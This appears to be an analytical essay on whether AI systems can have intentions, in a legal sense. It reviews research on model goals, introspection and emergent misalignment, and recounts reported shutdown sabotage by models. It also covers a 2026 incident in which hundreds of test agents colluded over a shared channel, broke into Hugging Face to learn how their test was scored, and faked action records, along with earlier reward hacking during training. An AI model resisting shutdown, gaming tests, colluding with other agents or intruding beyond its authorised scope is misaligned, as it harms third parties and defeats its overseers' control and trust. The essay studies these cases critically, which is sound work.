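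Later programs do not need a short list of answers to choose from. Jerry Tang and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could use fMRI scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing or silently telling themselves. They first had to scan each person for about sixteen hours, and the method failed if the person deliberately thought about something else. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues used electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement to decode sentences that people with severe paralysis imagined saying. In the best case, the program got 74 per cent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000.

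Decoding someone's silent words would not reveal whether he meant them, because, as Duff observes, the same words can express a decision or an idle fancy. His confidence would also be hard to judge from words like "he's probably gone home", which might express anything from mild hope to near-certainty.

None of these studies recovers a past state of mind. The suitcase program needed scans from the moment when the person saw the risk, and offenders are not being scanned when they commit crimes. Vilares and colleagues suggest that future studies might try to recreate the original state by showing a defendant pictures of the scene. An experiment that Jesse Rissman, Henry Greely and Anthony Wagner published in 2010 gives some reason to doubt that this would work. They scanned people who were looking at new faces and faces they had studied earlier. A program could detect quite accurately whether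 a person thought she recognized a face, but once her belief was taken into account, it could barely detect whether she had actually seen the face before. If the warehouse owner has come to believe over the past year that he never thought about the watchman, a scan of his memory might show only that belief.

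## Definitions and tests of goals in AI systems

Researchers can put an AI model in the same situation hundreds of times, alter a sentence or an internal signal, and record what it does. Nobody can rerun the warehouse owner's decision to strike the match with one thing changed, so these experiments could give better evidence about a model's goals than courts have about a defendant's intentions. But researchers first have to decide what would count as a goal.

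### Three meanings of "goal"

A model's goal can mean the objective its developers trained it on, the outcome its behaviour tends towards, or an inner state that represents an outcome and drives the model towards it. Only the last resembles what a realist means by an intention.

The three can differ, as they did in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a reward. The program earned its reward by touching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program ran past it to the end. Its training objective was to reach the coin, but its behaviour tended towards the end of the level. The way it played does not show whether it represented the end of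 the level as a destination or only had a habit of running right and jumping over whatever was in the way.

Most of today's AI agents are language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train with rewards for good answers and completed tasks. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, list six influences on what such an agent pursues: the text it learned from, two kinds of reward training, the standing instructions from the company that runs it, the user's request, and the surroundings it works in. They conclude that an agent's goals are its own, since no human fully shares or knows them. They use "goals" in the behavioural sense, and say that legal penalties can influence an agent as long as it acts as if it were pursuing goals.

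### A definition of intention, step by step

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply to machines. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that a person intends an outcome of an action if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine this idea so that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

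Their first example closely resembles the warehouse fire. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented figures, that he values the insurance money at 100 points, the trouble of starting a fire at −10, and the loss of Alice's car at −20.

| | Burn the garage | Leave it alone | Leave it alone, but the insurer pays anyway | Leave it alone, but the car burns anyway |
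|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Trouble | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's car | −20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Total | 70 | 0 | 100 | −20 |

Bob burns the garage because burning it is worth 70 to him and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 100. He therefore has no reason to burn it other than the insurance, so he intends to get the insurance. If the car were going to burn anyway, burning the garage would still be better for him than leaving it alone, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

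The general version compares what the agent actually does with an alternative. It fixes a set of outcomes, Y, at the values they would have if the agent acted as it did, and requires that

expected value of the actual choice ≤ expected value of the alternative, with Y fixed.

Y must also be as small as possible. Holding both the insurance and the car fixed would satisfy the inequality, since leaving the garage alone would then be worth 80. But holding the insurance fixed is enough by itself, so Y excludes the car. Without this requirement, every side effect could count as intended. Y can still contain several outcomes, which covers people who act for several reasons. Ward and colleagues give the example of a woman who donates to charity to help others, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, though none of these reasons would have been enough alone.

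The definition gives a definite answer about the warehouse owner who would be mildly pleased by the watchman's death. Suppose the insurance is again worth 100 points to him, the trouble of starting the fire subtracts 10, and the death adds d. The fire is then worth 90 + d to him, and having the insurance without the fire is worth 100. If d is 10 or less, the insurance alone explains why he lit the fire, and he did not intend the death. If d is more than 10, he would have lit the fire even if the insurer had already paid, and he intended both the payout and the death. This is a sensible place to draw the line between purpose and knowledge, although it requires there to be a fact about whether the death mattered more to him than the trouble of starting a fire.

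The definition does not solve the closeness problem. The explorers in the cave would still use the dynamite if the fat man were going to die anyway but his body would keep blocking the passage, so the definition implies that they do not intend his death. A modeller could avoid this result by treating his death and the clearing of the passage as a single outcome, but then the modeller would have decided what the explorers intended.

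Ward and colleagues also correct a flaw in the earlier definition, under which an agent intends only the best possible outcome of its choice. They imagine a program that recommends videos and benefits when people watch them. It shows someone addictive videos, and he watches. Occasionally a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which benefits the program even more, though it can't make this happen. Under the earlier definition, the program intends only the watching that happens while the viewer is asleep. The revised definition counts as intended only the watching that the program caused.

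Halpern treats the degree of blame separately from intention. It depends on how much more likely the agent thought the harm was, given what he did, than it would have been under an alternative, and on what the alternative would have cost him:

blame = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N.

N sets how much costs count as an excuse. Suppose the warehouse owner thinks the watchman has a 90 per cent chance of dying if the fire is set tonight and a 10 per cent chance if it is set in a week, and that waiting would cost the owner 9 points. The owner's blame is then 0.8 × (N − 9) ÷ N, which is 0.08 if N is 10 and about 0.73 if N is 100. The facts about the owner's mind are the same in both cases, and someone else has to choose N, just as someone has to choose the values in a sentencing table.

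### From a definition to a test

The calculation about Bob requires knowing what he values, and nobody knows what a trained model values. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test. The tester guarantees an outcome in advance, and if the system then changes what it does, it intended that outcome. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the first CoinRun program, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another program, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

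They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance.

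The test gave a misleading result in the last example. GPT-4 translated a French text that gave instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. The obvious explanation is that the added sentence also revealed what the text was about. Changing a prompt rarely changes only one thing, just as telling the warehouse owner that the insurer has already paid might also make him suspect a police trap. Each example was also a single conversation, so the examples illustrate the test but are weaker evidence of what GPT-4 tended to do.

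*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) offers a graded measure of intention for investigating accidents. It uses the lowest and highest probabilities of harm that the system's possible actions could have produced. The difference between them is the system's agency, and its "intention quotient" is the fraction of that range lying below the probability its actual behaviour produced. If a self-driving car could have made a collision anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent likely, and its driving made it 70 per cent likely, its agency was 0.8 and its intention quotient was (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or 0.75.

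A high quotient is a reason to suspect that an agent intended an outcome, but it doesn't show whether the agent aimed at the outcome or only knew it would happen. Bob could have made the destruction of Alice's car certain or impossible, and he made it certain, so his quotient for that outcome is 1. Yet he did not intend it under Ward and colleagues' definition.

### One behaviour, opposite goals

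Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their original definition if the system always does what is best by its own values and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Without some such assumption, behaviour does not reveal goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by dividing an agent into a reward function, which says how much it values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. Suppose an insurance program pays every valid claim. Two accounts fit everything it does:

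- It values paying at 1 and refusing at 0, and it always picks the option with the highest value.
- It values paying at 0 and refusing at 1, and it always picks the option with the lowest value.

A program that valued nothing and had a rule to pay would behave the same way, because for any behaviour and any set of values, even an empty one, some planner turns those values into that behaviour. Watching the program for longer cannot show what it values, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict its every action.

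Their main result is that choosing the simplest account that fits a person's behaviour does not identify his aims. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the account. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. The account on which the person values nothing and just follows his rule is about as simple as the behaviour. A realistic account of someone with aims, biases and lapses is more complicated. Reversing both its values and its planner gives an account that is about as complicated and has the opposite aims.

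This goes further than the two interpretations of the warehouse fire, which both assumed that the owner was rational. In practice, people rule out the perverse account of the insurance program without thinking about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. It is reasonable to extend it to other people, who have similar brains and needs, but less clear how far to extend it to a language model, which can produce humanlike sentences for reasons that may not be humanlike.

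The theorem concerns only evidence from behaviour, but developers have other evidence about an AI model. They know how they trained it, which makes some accounts of its goals more plausible than others, though CoinRun shows that a model need not acquire the goal its training rewarded. They can also examine the model's internal workings.

### Whether models have stable preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500. A system with consistent preferences that ranks A above B and B above C should also rank A above C. Small models often broke this rule, but the largest did so in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. By fitting a scale of values to the choices, the researchers calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese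 life.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell challenged this kind of finding in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that models' answers to questions about values shifted with small changes in how they presented the questions. The ranking of lives also depended on forcing the model to choose, since GPT-4o usually answered that it was indifferent when given that option.

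The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found is probably real, but it may not reflect strong preferences. Someone who likes two bookshops equally but has to name one a thousand times may name the same one slightly more often because it comes to mind first. His answers would form a consistent ranking even if he would not walk an extra yard to reach that shop. The models were also only answering questions, and their choices affected no one's life.

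In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how fully models use their abilities when given a task. A model can fail because it lacks an ability or because it does not fully use the abilities it has. To separate the two, the researchers tested each model on small parts of a task, such as taking measurements and carrying out a plan, and used the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole task. They defined goal-directedness as the share of the improvement over random behaviour that the model achieved, out of the improvement its abilities allowed. If random behaviour would score 2, the model's abilities would allow a score of 10, and it scored 8, its goal-directedness would be 6 ÷ 8, or 75 per cent. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouragement in the prompt made only a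 modest difference. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly similar across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a real feature of the model. But the researchers supplied the goals, so the results do not show whether the models had any of their own.

Alexander Hägele and colleagues looked at failures in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into bias, which is how far the results were off on average, and variance, which is how much they differed from one another. They defined incoherence as

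variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

Hägele and colleagues measured the incoherence of AI models' failures, which is the share of error that comes from random variation rather than consistent bias. An archer whose arrows all land in one spot three inches left of the target has an incoherence of 0, and one whose arrows scatter evenly around the target has an incoherence of 1. A model pursuing the wrong goal should score close to 0. The models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in some experiments and less so in others.

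This is evidence against inferring a lasting hidden aim from a model's single harmful act, especially one at the end of a long task. It does not show that the model had no aim on that occasion. A man who stabs someone in a quarrel may have meant to wound them, even though he might not do it again if he relived the evening a hundred times.

### Changing a model from the inside

To show that an inner state drives behaviour, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes. An early example is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), in which Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a neural network that moved a mouse through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven places in the network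 where activity tracked the position of the cheese. By altering this activity, they could often send the mouse to a square they chose.

This comes close to the realist's picture. The network contained a representation with fairly definite content, the location of the cheese, and that representation helped cause the mouse's movements. The mouse's visits to the corner show that other factors also influenced its movements.

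A language model trained further on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's Miles Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that was unusually strong in such models and that also appeared when a model processed the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding the pattern to an ordinary model made its answers malicious, and suppressing it in a malicious model improved its answers. Training a malicious model on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored its original behaviour.

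The pattern therefore helped cause what the models wrote, but it resembles a character trait more than an intention. A man may be spiteful without having decided to harm anyone, and a court must find that he meant to kill before it convicts him of murder. This experiment did not identify a state whose content was a particular harm to a particular person. The mouse had a state with definite content, but it was playing a very simple game.

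### Models' reports about themselves

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always show why they answer as they do. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint made a model change its answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The other explanations left out the hint, as the shoppers left out position when they explained their choice of stockings.

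Dillon Plunkett and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained models to make choices, for example between apartments, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The models never saw the weights written down. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the models' answers were fairly accurate, and became more accurate with practice. This is a better test than Nisbett and Wilson could run on people, because the researchers chose the weights and so knew each model's right answer. Arbel and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that models can reliably discover their own goals by introspection, since the weights were settings for narrow choices that the models made on request.

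Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested models' knowledge of their current internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added that activity to a model while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. When he added nothing, it almost never reported an injected thought.

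In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a model's answer as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. But if he had also added the internal activity for "bread" at an earlier point, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model therefore seems to have judged whether it had intended a word partly from a record of its earlier internal activity, and not only from the text. This is a limited kind of special access, and outside interference can corrupt it. The people in the choice blindness experiments also gave reasons for choices that somebody else had arranged.

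All the models in these three studies are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse. A model's sincere-sounding report about its intentions is some evidence of them, but weaker evidence than a person's report, because the model learned to talk about intentions from people describing their own.

### Clearer instructions and an apparent motive

The wording of a test can make a model appear to have a motive. The research group Palisade gave models a series of problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. According to Arbel and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers told it to "allow the machine to be shut down" than when they told it to "allow yourself to be shut down". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said they would never run again.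 These results suggest a wish to survive.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reexamined the experiment. They noticed that the models had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, which could conflict. When they added that the shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, the models they tested stopped resisting. This result fits a model that was trying to finish its work, because one trying to survive should have kept resisting even after learning that finishing mattered less.

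Confusion about priorities is therefore the better explanation for those models, though a model with a weak tendency towards self-preservation could also obey a clear order. But *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, a Palisade paper from later that year, reported that some newer models interfered with shutdown even when the instructions plainly forbade it, up to 97 per cent of the time in one condition. Their disobedience could still come from an excessive drive to complete the task rather than from self-preservation. To find out, researchers would have to test whether a model resists shutdown when it has no task left to finish.

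In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported remarkable conversations with chimpanzees, but when Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs copied what the teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues think some AI research repeats the mistakes of that period by relying on striking anecdotes, omitting control conditions, and describing models' behavior with words such as "pretend" and "want", which assume what the research is supposed to show. They do not claim that models could never scheme.

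Their criticism is strongest against studies that publish a few alarming transcripts, and weaker where a mental description makes a testable prediction. The hypothesis that o3 was protecting itself implied that o3 would ignore a clarified instruction, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda could test the hypothesis and show that it was probably wrong. Replacing "wants to survive" with "produces shutdown-avoiding outputs" would have been more cautious, but would not have suggested which experiment to do next.

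### Law without a guilty machine

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a way for courts to assign liability without waiting for researchers to settle how to define and test for goals in AI systems. They argue that current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, so a rule that requires intent could let people escape responsibility by acting through machines. They would hold the companies and people who design and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care to reduce the risk of harm, or treat a system as intending the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

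The first option needs no facts about a machine's mind. The second resembles the presumption in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith*, which was unjust because Smith might not have foreseen what a reasonable person would. That objection has little force where nobody is punishing the machine. Objective standards also still allow blame to be graded by the states of mind of the people involved. Someone who sends out an AI agent to ruin a rival acts purposely, while someone who never considered that it might harm anyone is at most negligent. But the proposal does not grade blame by the system's own state, so no one is to blame for a harm unless some person was at least careless.

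Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using facts about an AI system as evidence against the people behind it. They treat the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for care. If developers rewarded a system specifically for getting around copyright protection, a court could infer that they intended infringement. If they instructed it to maximize user engagement regardless of the consequences, and this foreseeably produced harmful content, the instruction would point to recklessness or negligence. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to how some American courts have decided what a corporation knew by combining what different employees knew.

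A reward that developers chose is good evidence of what they wanted, but CoinRun shows that it can be poor evidence of what the system came to pursue. A court might learn that the developers wanted the coin and still not know why the system ran past it. Mukherjee and Chang argue that developers can't call a harm unforeseeable if their system's logs contained a prediction of it. But as a proxy for foresight, the logs show only what the developers should have known. That is enough for negligence but not for recklessness or knowledge, since it's possible that nobody read them.

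*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems before anything goes wrong. Evaluators would rate each system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, initiative, coherence and persistence over time, then average the ratings. Systems with higher averages would need closer supervision or tighter limits. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels. Chiappetta and Mahari say the test still needs validation.

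Averaging the ratings hides a difference that matters for blame. A system rated 3 on every quality averages 3.0, and so does one rated 0 on foresight and 4, 4, 4 and 3 on the other qualities, although the second cannot anticipate any harm it causes. Chiappetta and Mahari partly deal with this by recommending different safeguards for different ratings. Their score also measures a general capacity, so it could not show whether a machine intended a particular harm. A court trying a person for murder assumes that he is capable of intentions and has to decide whether he intended this death.

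### Which system has the goal

Anyone who claims that an AI agent intended a harm has to identify the agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and uses cheap open-source agents, which consult an outside mapping service. Months later, the FBI tells the user that his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the copy that approved the connection.

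A goal might belong to a model, meaning the trained network that all its copies share, or to an instance, which is one running copy with its own instructions and memory. It might also belong to a group of instances that work together, perhaps built on different companies' models. Developers may also replace an agent's network, instructions and memory one after another until nothing of the original is left. With a human defendant, the body normally settles who acted, but a single conversation with a language model may run on chips in several countries.

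A model's apparent goal could also belong to a role it is playing. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a language model is best understood as playing characters, which it can take up and drop as the text requires. A model that writes a murderer's threats for a novel does not threaten anyone, just as an actor playing Iago does not intend to ruin Othello. Wang and colleagues found that the activity that made models malicious also appeared when they processed the words of unpleasant characters, which fits this view. The effect of telling a model that it will never run again fits too, because the statement may cue a familiar kind of story. However, when an agent playing a blackmailer can send emails, its victim receives a real threat. The model may also lack anything comparable to the actor's own intention to perform.

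Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each act by an AI to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals so that penalties reach the one that caused the harm. They illustrate thick identification with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does wrong and the law always punishes Anna, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares what happens to Anna. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. How to count agents therefore depends on what they want, which their behaviour leaves uncertain.

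Arbel and colleagues propose creating a legal entity in which goals would have to become coherent. An "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AI systems run, with its own money, contracts and liability in court. It could act only through a secure digital certificate, which would tie every act to its owners. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to achieve anything, so they would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies whose managers chose these systems badly would lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents that respond to fines.

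The argument assumes that AI systems care about future resources steadily enough to protect them, which the evidence on coherence makes uncertain for long tasks. It also assumes that competition removes badly run companies before they do serious damage. If the argument worked, courts would have something they could deter. Blame requires more, because a company that pays damages whenever breaking the law is profitable has responded perfectly to its incentives. To blame it as people blame the warehouse owner, a court would need to find that something in it recognized the harm as a reason to stop and went ahead anyway.

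## Incident investigations: attributing motives to AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which numbered in the hundreds, wrote out their reasoning as they worked and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Investigators therefore had a running record of what the intruders wrote to themselves during the break-in, which prosecutors almost never have.

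*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest study of that record. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

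### The test and the break-in

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not let anyone in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

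Each agent was supposed to work alone. On 8 July, some of them discovered they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents joined in over the next few days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

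### Answers or the scorer

According to the first accounts, the agents were after the answers. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agent was trying to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Willison (2026) gave the same account on 22 July. OpenAI's technical report in August also described agents that looked for solutions online.

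Wijk and colleagues had a good reason to disagree. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, about two days before hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face. They held back from submitting these flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Many then looked for ways to deceive the scorer. Some began searching for a way into Hugging Face, hoping that records of other test runs would show how the scorer worked.

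This was an accidental version of Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, with the flags as the guaranteed outcome. The agents could already produce the flags and carried on, so they were not after the flags alone. They might still have wanted worked solutions that used the specified flaw, although many were already confident that their task had no such solution.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. How they thought the test worked explains actions that would otherwise make little sense. People explain one another the same way when they say a man is searching a drawer because he thinks his keys are in it.

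To count the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The model could attribute several motives to each agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
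| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

With counts of 97 and 89, at least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so the counts do little to separate the rival motives. The model also chose a main motive for each agent: the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say that they had no time to check these classifications carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts in order to learn about the scorer. The order of events is better evidence for their conclusion than the percentages.

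Some of the leading agents had motives of their own. The agent that started the main message board became interested in Hugging Face after noticing a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. An agent that later coordinated much of the attack wrote that logs of earlier attempts at its own task might be useful even if all of them had failed. Another hoped Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test, which would let it replace the impossible targets with easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Wijk and colleagues add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting.

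The accounts agree that the agents' general aim was to pass the test without doing it as OpenAI intended. They disagree about what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. Many of the agents may have had nothing specific in mind, like a burglar who breaks into an office to look for "anything useful" without having decided between the safe and the filing cabinet.

### Loyalty, orders and habit

A desire to pass the test does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the other agents information. One agent had promised to run such an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went ahead after another agent urged it to keep its word. Agents sometimes described this kind of help as altruistic.

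Many of these volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. One of them reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". But others shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, which is harder to explain as self-interest.

Agents that found the message board may also have treated the requests and assignments they received from other agents as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes that this habit carried over to unauthorized channels. A trained habit of cooperating makes it less likely that the agents had decided for themselves to put the group first, but it does not rule out a wish to help, since people also learn to be helpful.

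OpenAI's explanation starts earlier, with what training had rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward for it. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular date as its "updated" time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time.

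The agent's purpose is much easier to identify in the second case, because every step served the one instruction it had received. In the first, several days of work, a mistaken theory about the scorer and requests from hundreds of other agents came between an ExploitGym task and the attack on Hugging Face, and any of these could have changed what an agent was trying to do.

### Knowing that it was out of bounds

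The evidence that agents knew they were breaking the rules is clearer than the evidence about their motives. Wijk and colleagues used AI models to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew. They found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was allowed, and agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was not part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

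A sample of that size cannot show that all 700 attackers understood this. But the published remarks are specific, and the agents wrote them before anyone had accused them.

These doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and first asked the other agents whether they objected. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the third agent appears to have complied. The attack on the company that hosted the dataset continued.

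A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that thought about warning a human, but none of them gave a warning. One noted that reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Another saw no user to tell and did not look for another way to report the problem.

### Whether the target seemed real

An agent could know that Hugging Face was outside its task and still believe that the company's systems were part of a simulation. In criminal law, this would be a question about knowledge of a circumstance, like whether a courier knows that there are drugs in the bag. Similarly, someone who shoots an actor with a gun he believes is a prop does not know that he is firing a real weapon.

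Some of the agents' remarks suggest that they thought the target was real. One agent called something it had found a "massive real HF security breach artifact", and the agent that considered sending the email worried about contacting a "real researcher". Others distinguished Hugging Face's systems from the program that the test had told them to attack. The agents knew that they were being tested, but they could still have thought that some of what they encountered was real, just as a learner driver taking her driving test knows that the pedestrians are real.

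Still, this evidence consists of a few remarks. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across the whole set of transcripts, but none was for beliefs about whether the target was real. The agents that made these remarks probably meet the Model Penal Code's high-probability standard for knowledge if their words express beliefs, but we can infer little from the remarks about the hundreds of other agents.

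This question could matter more in another case from the same month. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. If a model has been told that every machine it can reach is part of an exercise, but a configuration error connects it to a real company, it may attack that company believing that nobody will be harmed. A model that knew the truth could act in just the same way. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know what the model had been told, whether it noticed any signs that the target was real, and what it did next. The people who set up such a test could be careless whatever the model believed.

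### How far to trust the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on AI models to read them. They estimate that the computing would have cost about $400,000 if OpenAI had not provided it free. The record was fairly complete. They could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them.

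The interpretation is less secure. The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about one in twenty of the attackers. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous". This weakness matters most for the claims about motive, because a credulous reader tends to accept the reasons an agent gives and to find a plan where there was only a series of guesses.

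Human readers made mistakes too. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The agents had also faked commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The investigators saw only small, obvious tests of this technique, but they might have missed subtler ones. The faked entries were records of actions, though, and a search for agents that planned to disguise their written reasoning found none. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. The reasoning was therefore probably not written to deceive a human reader, but it could still leave out what influenced an agent, as it did in the experiments with hinted answers.

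OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase many other passages, sometimes without being sure what they meant. Outsiders cannot check those paraphrases. METR also depends on companies agreeing to give it access, and the investigators acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

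### How much the evidence says about intention

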